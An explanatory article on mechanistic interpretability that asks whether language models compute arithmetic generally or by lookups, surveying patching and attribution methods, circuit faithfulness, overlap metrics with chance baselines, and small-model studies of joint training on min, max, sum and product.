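# Does a model perform a general mathematical operation or task-specific lookups? What attribution overlap across tasks can show

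## What is the difference between a general operation and a set of lookups?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines it as the study of the mechanisms behind a network's ability to generalise, that is, to handle inputs outside its training data. Arithmetic is a standard test case because the answers are easy to check and quite different methods can produce the same answer.

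Suppose a language model is given the list 3, 7 and correctly answers separate requests for the minimum (3), maximum (7), sum (10) and product (21). It may be calculating these answers or recalling them, and it may use the same internal parts for all four tasks or different parts for each. Researchers score how much each part contributes to each task (attribution) and compare the sets of high-scoring parts across tasks (overlap). The mechanisms a model might be using determine what the overlap can show.

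### Three ways to get from 3, 7 to 21

The simplest method is a stored table, in which the network's weights hold one association from "product, 3, 7" to 21 and another from "sum, 3, 7" to 10, with nothing connecting them. For operands from 0 to 99, a full table has 10,000 entries per operation, or 5,050 if the network ignores the order of the operands. Large language models have billions of parameters, so size alone does not rule out a table.

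A network can also do arithmetic by combining partial rules. For the product of 3 and 7, one rule might favour multiples of 7, another odd answers (because both operands are odd) and another answers between 15 and 30. Only 21 meets all three. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found such combinations in four language models and called them a "bag of heuristics". On the prompt "226 − 68 =", for example, one unit in Llama3-8B raised the scores of all answers between 150 and 180, including the correct answer, 158.

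The network may instead carry out a procedure that works on any operands, such as column addition. For max, a procedure could pad the numbers to equal length and compare them digit by digit from the left until two digits differ. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, proposes a procedure that language models may actually use, in which they represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helices of the two operands.

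A general operation computes the answer from the operands and works across the whole input range, including inputs absent from training. A lookup uses a stored association to link particular inputs, or a narrow pattern of inputs, to an answer. By these definitions, the table and the partial rules both consist of lookups, but they differ in how wide a pattern each entry covers.

A general operation can include lookups, so the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. Column addition requires the sums of single digits, and a network may well store those hundred sums as separate facts. The procedure still counts as general, because the stored sums and the carrying rule together cover numbers of any length.

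### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words, numbers or pieces of them) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as adding to that vector. The layer reads from the running total at a token's position, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

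Two kinds of part do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: in the prompt "max of 3, 7 =", a head could copy information about the 7 to the position of the equals sign. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their results separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at each position without reference to the other positions. An MLP block's output is a weighted sum,

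output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where each a is the activation of one neuron on the current input and each v is a fixed vector that the neuron writes to the stream. A neuron whose v points towards the token "21" raises the logit of 21 whenever it fires.

In the models that Nikankin and colleagues examined, a few attention heads copied the operands and the operator to the final position, where MLP blocks in the middle and late layers raised the logit of the correct answer. Below, "component" means a head, an MLP block or a single neuron. Components are imperfect units of analysis because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, many neurons and heads are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that matters for both sum and product may therefore not do the same thing in each.

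### Generality and sharing

Generality concerns whether a network computes one operation generally across its inputs, while sharing concerns whether several operations use the same components. A network can have either property, both or neither.

| | Operations use the same components | Operations use different components |
|---|---|---|
| **General operation** | One circuit compares 3 with 7; min returns the smaller number and max the larger | Exact addition runs in one set of heads, exact multiplication in another |
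| **Lookups** | A neuron for "the answer ends in 5" raises 15 both for the sum of 7 and 8 and for the product of 3 and 5 | One group of neurons stores 3, 7 → 10 for sums; another stores 3, 7 → 21 for products |

An overlap score bears directly on the columns of this table, not the rows. The two are easy to confuse, perhaps because of the hypothesis that generalisation arises from shared computation, which Sharkey and colleagues call fundamental to deep learning. That hypothesis concerns sharing across inputs. A network that uses the same machinery to multiply 3 by 7 and 48 by 62 is more likely to multiply a new pair correctly, but it may use none of that machinery for addition.

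Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, built an example of general, shared circuits. They trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately, worked out its algorithm, copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model used the inserted addition circuits for both operations. Because the researchers inserted the circuits themselves, the result shows that such sharing is possible but gives little evidence of how often training produces it unaided.

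A network can learn the same operation twice, in different weights, instead of sharing one set of weights between tasks. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to compute a + b and c + d (modulo 100) through separate inputs and outputs. They then froze the weights, searched for the subset needed for a + b, and deleted it. In a feedforward network, accuracy on a + b fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 94%. In an LSTM, an older design that processes its input step by step, accuracy after the deletion was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d.

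Csordás and colleagues also had networks add and multiply using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them. The group concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. Neither network was a transformer, and individual weights are a finer unit than heads or neurons, so the result may not carry over. If it does, we should expect some overlap among min, max, sum and product simply because all four use the same two numbers as input and have their answer in the same place.

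A single neuron can belong partly to a general operation and partly to a lookup. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks recovered an arithmetic rule internally even when about 80% of their training labels were wrong, while also memorising the wrong labels. Partitioning the network showed some potential to improve generalisation, but the rule and the memorised labels stayed entangled at the level of neurons.

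### What accuracy and held-out operands can show

Accuracy doesn't show whether two tasks share a circuit, because a network with one comparison circuit for min and max gives the same answers as a network with two. It is some evidence of generality, but less than a high score suggests. For example, a rule for max that compares only the tens digits and picks the first number when they tie is right on 95.5% of random pairs from 0 to 99. The tens digits differ in 90% of pairs, the two numbers are equal in another 1%, and the rule gets half of the remaining 9% right. It fails when the tens digits match and the larger number comes second, so it returns 3 for the pair 3, 7.

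Real models use shortcuts of this kind. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models add two numbers with a heuristic that looks one digit ahead. A model writes the leftmost digit first, although carries come from the right. To write the 4 in 147 + 291 = 438, it has to include the carry from the tens column, which it can detect from 4 + 9 alone. When the column ahead sums to 9, the carry depends on digits further right, and the heuristic fails. The heuristic becomes less reliable with more operands, so a longer list is a harder test of sum than a new pair of numbers.

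Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, go further and argue that no finite record of correct answers establishes a rule. They take the argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has a record that fits addition, and it fits equally well a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

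One can build a deviant version of max or product in the same way. The difficulty is smaller for a bounded task, because a researcher who cares only about operands from 0 to 99 can test all 10,000 pairs. Doing so establishes which function the network computes on that range, but not how the network computes it, since a complete lookup table would also pass.

If the product of 3 and 7 was held out of the training data in every form, a network that answers 21 did not retrieve a stored entry for that pair. Both orderings have to be held out because all four operations are commutative. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) trained on one ordering of each sequence of operands and tested on others. This is the right way to test whether a model has learned that order doesn't matter, but a test for stored answers has to hold out every ordering. That is hard to do with a pretrained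 language model, because its training text almost certainly includes 3 × 7 = 21.

A model can pass a held-out test with only a partial rule. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a small transformer solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 and 7 − 5 perfectly. When the inputs ranged from 0 to 19, its accuracy was 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. The paper describes the earlier success as narrow extrapolation within the training domain, which seems right. But a network that has never trained on two-digit operands may also lack a usable representation of 15, in which case any procedure would fail.

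Success on held-out inputs is also stronger evidence of a general operation for some tasks than for others. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, chose binary addition and multiplication partly because a small change in the input can change the output abruptly, so a network cannot get new answers by interpolating smoothly between old ones. Max changes more smoothly, going from 7 to 8 when the list changes from 3, 7 to 3, 8, so a network could do well on unseen pairs by interpolating, without comparing the numbers.

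Failure on larger inputs also doesn't prove that a model relies on lookups. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models, all since superseded, to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. In most of the mistakes, the model had either misaligned the two numbers or mishandled a carry where a column summed to 9 or 10. These two errors accounted for 87.9% of mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carrying errors looked largely independent, so a model that slips on each borderline carry with probability p would get n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.05, it would have a 60% chance of getting ten of them right. A model that performed column addition unreliably would make errors like these, but the errors don't prove that these models were doing so.

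Two other kinds of behavioural test check more than whether the answer is right. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit recursive rule for addition and asked for every intermediate state. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct sequence of states. The model must have reached the other 66 correct answers in some other way, which could still have been general. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and counts how often a model still gives the ordinary answer. Less capable models kept reverting to standard arithmetic even after many examples of the new rule. But a model that had a perfectly general adder and no way to redirect it would also revert.

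### Patching, ablation and circuits

To find out how a network reaches an answer, researchers intervene on its components. In activation patching, they use two prompts that differ minimally but have different correct answers, such as a clean prompt, "max of 3, 7 =", and a corrupted one, "max of 3, 9 =". They save the activations from the corrupted run, then rerun the clean prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and compare the logits of 7 and 9. If the logit of 9 rises relative to that of 7, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

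Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of patching determines what it tests. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose two heads both copy the 7 to the final position, and either is enough. Corrupting one changes nothing because the other still supplies the 7, so a researcher who tests each head only for necessity misses both.

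The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much. Changing the list from 3, 7 to 3, 9 alters the max, the sum and the product but not the min, so that pair of lists can't be used to study min. Changing the list to 4, 9 alters all four answers. Changing the word "max" to "min" while keeping the numbers identifies components that help select the operation, but misses those that process 3 and 7 the same way in both prompts.

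In ablation, which needs no second prompt, the researcher switches a component off by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching because ablation removes everything the component contributes, including functions unrelated to the task, and tends to push the network further from its normal state.

The components that prove responsible for a task make up its circuit. Nikankin and colleagues patched each head and MLP block at each position, using 100 prompts per operation for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They then set every component outside the circuit to its average and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived, a quantity called faithfulness:

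F(circuit) = [L(circuit) − L(nothing)] / [L(whole model) − L(nothing)]

L is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit, and the words in brackets name what the researchers left intact. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated. Their circuit for Llama3-8B averaged 0.96 across the four operations.

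A score that high shows where the model does the computation, but not how. Nikankin and colleagues later found the bag of heuristics in the circuit that scored 0.96, and a circuit made entirely of table entries could score just as well. The result also holds only for prompts like those in the experiment, a limit that Heimersheim and Nanda say applies to all patching. Patching single neurons is also slow. Llama3-8B has more than 400,000 of them, and each patch requires its own run, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

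## How is attribution overlap between two tasks measured?

To measure the overlap between two tasks, such as min and max, researchers use the same procedure to find a circuit for each task, then compare the two circuits. They write pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, choose a metric that summarises the model's answer, estimate how much each component affects that metric, and keep the highest-scoring components as the task's circuit. The choices made at each step, including how to compare the circuits, can raise or lower the measured overlap without any change in what the model computes.

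### Prompt pairs and output metrics

For max, a pair might be "max of 3, 7 =" and "max of 4, 9 =", and the same two lists work for the other three operations. Real studies use many pairs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted each circuit from 1,000 pairs, and for addition matched each two-digit problem with another at random.

A common metric is the logit difference, here the logit of 7 minus the logit of 9. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that this metric cancels out anything that raises both answers equally, such as a component that only detects that a number should come next. Li and Subramani instead used the log-probability of the correct answer. With that metric, a component can receive a score for raising the probability of numbers in general relative to words, as long as its activation differs between the two prompts. All four operations have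 numbers as answers, so such components could appear in all four circuits and inflate the overlap.

Log-probability is more convenient when an answer spans several tokens, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up. Some models, including Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, write 21 as two tokens, 2 and 1. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for arithmetic circuits in Llama 3.1 but not in those two models when they built *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

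### Estimating every patching effect at once

As a formula, activation patching measures

effect = L(clean prompt, with a replaced by a′) − L(clean prompt)

where L is the metric, a is the component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ is its activation on the corrupted one. Every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind.

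Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

score = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient, ∂L/∂a, is the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation. Multiplying each rate by the change in that number and adding the results estimates the effect of patching. The estimate is exact if the gradient stays constant over the change. For example, suppose a head's output is (0.2, 1.0) on the clean prompt and (0.6, 0.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (−1, 2). The score is 0.4 × (−1) + (−0.5) × 2 = −1.4, so patching this head should lower the logit difference by about 1.4.

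Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the gradient for every activation in one backward pass. Scoring the whole model on one pair therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than patching for all the heads at all positions of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He finds the approximation decent for small activations, such as a head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends using the scores to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them.

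Researchers usually combine the scores from many pairs. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each score before averaging. Otherwise, if a component helps on some prompts and hurts on others, as a rough heuristic might, its scores could average out to nearly zero.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to the connections, or edges, between components. It multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of a later component. Two tasks can use the same heads and MLP blocks but route information between them along different edges.

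Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts:

score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a

Here z and z′ are the network's input vectors for the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts, and the sum runs over m values of k, usually with m = 5. Li and Subramani let k run from 0 to m − 1, so the path starts at the corrupted prompt and stops one step short of the clean one.

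The averaging helps where the metric levels off. Suppose the metric rises one for one with some activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching lowers the metric by 1. The gradient at 2 is zero, so plain attribution patching scores the component 0. If the activation moves evenly along the path, EAP-IG takes gradients at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. These are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6. Multiplying by the change in activation, −2, gives −1.2, which is much closer to the true effect of −1.

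Relevance patching (RelP) also multiplies an activation difference by a gradient, but it computes the gradient differently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as running backpropagation through a replacement model with the same outputs and simpler nonlinearities. For instance, Llama's MLP blocks apply the function u × sigmoid(u), and RelP treats the sigmoid factor as a constant. It does the same with the attention weights and the scaling factor that normalises the residual stream. Where two activations are multiplied together, it halves the gradient to avoid counting their effect twice. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients that the group tested.

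Holding the attention weights constant stops gradients from passing through the calculation that determines where a head attends, so a component that works only by directing a later head towards the 7 rather than the 3 receives no attribution. This could be a serious omission for min and max, because a model might compute both by selecting which operand to copy.

### Where the gradient estimate fails

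Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching badly underestimates a component's effect.

One problem is saturated attention, where a head already attends almost entirely to one token, so its attention weights barely respond to small changes. Suppose a head divides its attention between 3 and 7 and gives the 7 a weight of 0.999. Patching in the corrupted query (the vector that determines what the head attends to) might reduce that weight to 0.27, a drop of 0.73. The gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only about 0.008. The group recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

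The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the answer, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.9, so the true total is 0.1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. To reduce this error, the group repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In one test, the three worst misses that this procedure corrected had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. Cancellation fits the first two but not the third.

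The improved method, AtP\*, combines both remedies. The group still recommends running exact patching on the top-scoring components to remove false positives. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on the effects the scores may have missed.

Measured overlap depends on whether a method makes the same errors on both tasks. It will be too low if a head contributes to both max and min but saturation hides its effect on max, and too high if the method overrates the same components on every task.

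### Which scoring method finds the best circuits?

Mueller and colleagues compared methods by ranking a model's edges, building circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measuring the faithfulness of each. Faithfulness has the same form as in the previous section, except that L is now the logit difference and everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the corrupted prompt. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, the two summary scores are

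CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits depart from the behaviour of the whole model, so 0 is best.

On addition and subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, compared with 0.01 for EAP and 0.00 for EAP-IG. Attribution patching on whole components did much worse than either EAP method, with 0.26, or 0.16 with integrated gradients. Part of that gap arises because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges when it measures circuit size, so component circuits can't be as sparse. EAP-IG had the best average across the benchmark, but plain EAP did better on a set of hard science questions, with 0.18 against 0.22.

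Exact patching of every edge did not reliably beat the approximations. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.03. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the difference. They also point out that exact patching, like attribution, tests edges one at a time and can mispredict the effect of changing many together.

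The evidence on RelP is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that it beat integrated gradients in almost all their tests on subject-verb agreement, where about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly. They also report that it was the best attribution method on MIB. But Li and Subramani ablated each circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating a random set of the same size. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the extra loss averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy with EAP-IG and only 11% with RelP. For circuits of single neurons, the two methods were about equal, at 49% and 50%.

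The two methods also pick different components. In the same experiments, their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index (shared components as a fraction of all components in either circuit) of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradients on the corrupted prompt, whereas EAP-IG's run from the corrupted prompt towards the clean one, so some of the disagreement may come from the direction of patching. Whatever the cause, comparing a min circuit from one method with a max circuit from the other would provide little evidence about min and max.

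Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a ranking by training instead of calculating it directly from gradients. At each training step, they choose a random budget k and give each component a weight between 0 and 1,

weight = σ(s + c)

where s is the component's current score, σ is the sigmoid function and c is the constant that makes the weights add up to k. Each component then outputs a blend of its normal and corrupted activations in proportion to its weight, and gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps giving the clean answer. Because k varies, the final scores rank the components for circuits of every size. Because many components change at once, the training can also register components that back each other up, which one-at-a-time methods miss.

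The edge version of this method led the MIB leaderboard when the paper came out in September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The size of that lead is hard to interpret because CPR averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, so circuits that behaved exactly like the whole model would score 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the correct answer several times over. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that work against that answer, even though those components may be part of the model's mechanism.

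Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because faithfulness has no upper limit and large circuits dominate the average. They propose an alternative, compactness, which measures how often a circuit still ranks the clean answer above the corrupted one and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, their method either beats integrated gradients or comes close, depending on the component type. Overlap studies usually compare small circuits, so this closer result is probably more relevant to them than the CPR result.

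The same paper reports that rankings from weak gradient-based methods differ from its own for MLP blocks but not for attention heads. This is a problem for overlap studies because MLP blocks can make up most of a circuit. In Li and Subramani's experiments, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two versions of Gemma 2 2B, so the overlap between such circuits depends almost entirely on the components whose scores are least certain.

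### From scores to circuits

Li and Subramani used two cutoffs to turn scores into a circuit. They first took the top K% of components on each prompt pair, with K from 1 to 30. They then put a component in the task's circuit if it appeared in at least a proportion P of those sets. With K = 10% and P = 50%, a head belongs to the max circuit if it ranks in the top 10% on at least half of the max prompt pairs.

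One could also average the scores over all prompts and apply the cutoff once, which might keep narrow components that the consensus rule excludes. For example, a neuron that responds only to products in the twenties will never rank highly on half of all product prompts, so it fails the consensus rule however large its effect. If a model multiplies with many such neurons, the consensus rule could discard most of the mechanism before anyone compares the circuits.

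The consensus rule also produces circuits of different sizes for different tasks, and they often contain a much smaller share of the model's components than K. With K = 10% and P = 50%, neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B contained an average of 2,242 of the model's 239,616 MLP neurons, or just under 1%.

The overlap depends on the cutoff K. Two circuits that each contain every component are identical, so overlap reaches 1 at K = 100% for any pair of tasks. A curve of overlap against K is therefore more informative than a single value.

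### Measures of overlap

For circuits A and B, the Jaccard index is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where the numerator counts the components in both circuits and the denominator counts those in at least one. The overlap coefficient divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead:

O = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Suppose the max circuit has 20 components, the min circuit has 30, and they share 15. The Jaccard index is 15/35 = 0.43 and the overlap coefficient is 15/20 = 0.75. If all 20 of the max components were in the min circuit, the overlap coefficient would be 1 and the Jaccard index 0.67. The overlap coefficient ignores the difference in size, so it can show that one circuit contains the other but not how much else the larger one includes. A low Jaccard index can mean that the circuits are different or just that one is much bigger. When the circuits are the same size, each measure can be calculated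 from the other using J = O/(2 − O), where J is the Jaccard index and O is the overlap coefficient.

Both measures discard the scores, so a component that just makes the cutoff counts as much as the most important one, and two components on either side of the cutoff count as different even if their scores are almost equal. If the researchers ranked components by absolute value, both measures also ignore whether a component helps or hurts.

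Rank correlation avoids the cutoff by using all the scores. Spearman's version ranks the n components on each task and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a component's two ranks and there are no ties. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. It discards the size of the gaps between scores, and it gives the unimportant majority as much say as the important few. If two tasks rely on the same 20 components and the other 214 have scores close to zero, in an order that is mostly noise, ρ can be low even though the circuits are identical.

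The ordinary (Pearson) correlation takes the sizes of the scores into account, but a few very large scores can dominate it. There is some evidence that it is related to function. Arora, Acharya and colleagues ranked components on one task and tested that ranking on another, and the rankings transferred better between tasks whose scores had a higher Pearson correlation.

Cross-task faithfulness tests function directly. The researchers keep the circuit for task B intact, give every other component its corrupted activation, and run task A:

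F(A | B) = [L_A(circuit B) − L_A(nothing)] / [L_A(whole model) − L_A(nothing)]

This is the faithfulness formula from the previous section, with L_A as the metric on task A. When Hanna and colleagues compare tasks, they divide this value by the faithfulness of A's own circuit. The denominators cancel, leaving

relative F(A | B) = [L_A(circuit B) − L_A(nothing)] / [L_A(circuit A) − L_A(nothing)]

A value of 1 means that B's circuit performs task A as well as A's own circuit does. Unlike the Jaccard index, this measure is asymmetric, so the min circuit may perform max well even though the max circuit performs min badly.

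Cross-task faithfulness doesn't show which components the tasks share, and it can change abruptly when one of those components is missing. If the max circuit lacks only the head that carries the 3 to the final position, it may fail at min even though the two circuits are otherwise the same. A large circuit can also succeed at both tasks because it contains two separate mechanisms.

None of these measures can detect components that respond only to what both prompts in a pair share. In a pair such as "min of 3, 7 =" and "min of 4, 9 =", a head that only reads the word "min" has the same activation on both prompts, so its score is zero and replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on the other has no effect. Circuits found with such pairs therefore leave out the components that select the operation, which are the most likely to differ between min and max.

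### How much overlap would chance produce?

Whether a Jaccard index of 0.6 is high depends on the null baseline, which is the overlap expected if the tasks had no mechanism in common. The calculations below are illustrative and not based on measurements.

Start with two random circuits that each contain a fraction f of a model's N components. A component has a probability f² of being in both, so the circuits share about f²N components. Together they contain about 2fN − f²N. Dividing gives

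expected J ≈ f² / (2f − f²) = f / (2 − f)

The expected Jaccard index is about 0.05 at f = 10% and 0.18 at f = 30%. The overlap coefficient has a higher baseline, equal to f. The value of f should be the actual size of the circuits, not the cutoff K. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 0.94% of the neurons, and the expected Jaccard index for circuits of that size is 0.005.

Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution to test overlap against chance. It gives the probability that two random sets share a given number of members. Two sets of 23 components drawn at random from 234 share 2.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so sharing seven would be unusual.

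But attribution doesn't pick components evenly. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks and 208 are heads, and most of its top 10% are MLP blocks on every task that Li and Subramani tested. Suppose each of two circuits has 23 components, consisting of 22 randomly chosen MLP blocks and one randomly chosen head. The expected number of shared MLP blocks is 22 × 22/26 = 18.6, and the heads almost never match. The union contains 46 − 18.6 = 27.4 components, so

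expected J ≈ 18.6 / 27.4 = 0.68

The overlap between these circuits can't be low, because each leaves out only four of the 26 MLP blocks. They therefore share at least 18 blocks, and their Jaccard index is at least 18/28 = 0.64. Even that minimum would be highly significant under a hypergeometric test that ignored component types.

The effect is smaller in models with more heads. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP blocks and 672 heads, and Li and Subramani report that its top 10% for addition contained, on average, all 28 blocks and 42 heads. Two such circuits with randomly chosen heads would share the 28 blocks and about 2.6 heads, giving a Jaccard index of 0.28.

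Rank correlation has the same problem. If two tasks both rank all 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B above all 208 heads, and the order within each type is random, the expected value of ρ is about 0.30.

| Illustrative comparison | Baseline ignoring component type | Baseline matching component type |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, 23 of 234 components, 22 of them MLP blocks | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Jaccard index, 70 of 700 components, 28 of them MLP blocks | 0.05 | 0.28 |
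| Rank correlation, 26 MLP blocks all ranked above 208 heads | 0 | 0.30 |

One way to correct for chance is to rescale the result so that the baseline becomes 0 and perfect overlap stays at 1:

corrected J = (J − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If two of the 23-component circuits share 20 components, the Jaccard index is 20/26 = 0.77. The corrected value is 0.76 with the baseline that ignores component types and 0.28 with the baseline that matches them. Researchers can also report overlap separately for heads and MLP blocks, so that a few blocks that appear in every circuit don't hide differences among the heads.

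A baseline that matches component types may correct too much. If two tasks both depend on MLP blocks because both need computation that only those blocks perform, the matched baseline removes a real similarity. Matching by layer can have the same problem. If each circuit contains a tenth of the model's neurons, the Jaccard index expected by chance is 0.05, but it rises to 0.11 if both circuits take all their neurons from the same half of the layers. Whether to subtract that difference depends on whether using the same layers counts as sharing a mechanism.

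Cross-task faithfulness has no formula for its baseline, so researchers have to measure it by running random circuits through the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues report that on MIB, random circuits preserve almost none of the behaviour even when they contain half of the model. High cross-task faithfulness is therefore less likely to occur by chance than a high Jaccard index. But the components of those circuits were chosen without regard to type, and a random circuit with 22 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks might preserve considerably more.

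## Do small models trained on min, max, sum and product share their machinery?

Studies of small models trained from scratch come closest to answering this question, because the experimenter can choose which operations a model learns and whether it learns them separately or together. One study found that training on several list operations gives a model a common way of representing numbers. Another found that models trained on addition and subtraction use many of the same components for both. Neither study computed attribution overlap among min, max, sum and product, so each answers only part of the question.

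### Joint training on list operations

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on nested expressions such as max(3, min(7, 4, 9)), which equals 4. The operations were max, min, median, addition, product and an alternating sum, which alternately adds and subtracts the numbers. Addition, product and the alternating sum were modular, so the answer was the remainder after division by a fixed number n. With n = 20, the sum of 13 and 9 is 2, and the product of 3 and 7 is 1. Each number was a single token, and the models wrote out their working, solving the innermost operation first.

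For each task or mixture of tasks, the group trained models of many sizes and fitted a logistic curve to accuracy against the number of parameters. They defined the learning transition as the size at which the curve reaches 80% of its maximum, which is in effect the smallest model that can learn the task. Max and min needed the smallest models, followed by median and product. Addition and the alternating sum needed about ten times as many parameters, and so did product when n was prime.

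Training on an easy operation often let a smaller model learn a hard one, but some pairings gave no benefit:

| Training | Smallest model that learned the harder task |
|---|---|
| Addition with product, n not prime | 2.5 to 3.6 times smaller than for addition alone |
| Product with max, n prime | 2.6 times smaller than for product alone |
| Max and median first, then addition | 7 times smaller than for addition alone |
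| Addition with the alternating sum | No smaller |
| Addition with product, n prime | No smaller |

The group also trained models on every combination of max, min, median and addition, which is this section's set with median instead of product. With n = 10, training on other operations as well let models learn addition at less than half the size needed when training on addition alone.

Joint training gives a model more examples as well as more operations, so the group ran a simpler experiment on lists of three numbers. With early stopping, models trained on 900 addition problems solved about 50% of 100 held-out problems. When the training set also included the max and the median of the same 900 lists, accuracy on addition rose to 100%. The extra examples contained no sums, so they must have helped through something the operations have in common.

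The held-out test is weaker evidence that the models learned general operations. In the main experiments, the group randomly withheld 100 of the 1,000 possible ordered digit triplets, so other orderings of the same digits usually remained in the training data.

### What the operations have in common

Both et al. think that the easier tasks teach a model about numbers. They measured how similar the embeddings (starting vectors) of each pair of numbers were, averaged the results over models that had learned the task, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns.

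Models trained on addition alone had weakly structured embeddings. Those trained on product, with or without addition, had embeddings that put the numbers in order and separated odd from even. These embeddings also clustered numbers by the divisors of n. When n was 45, for example, numbers with the same remainder after division by 3 or 5 lay close together. No such clusters formed when n was 43, which is prime, and pairing addition with product didn't help in that case either.

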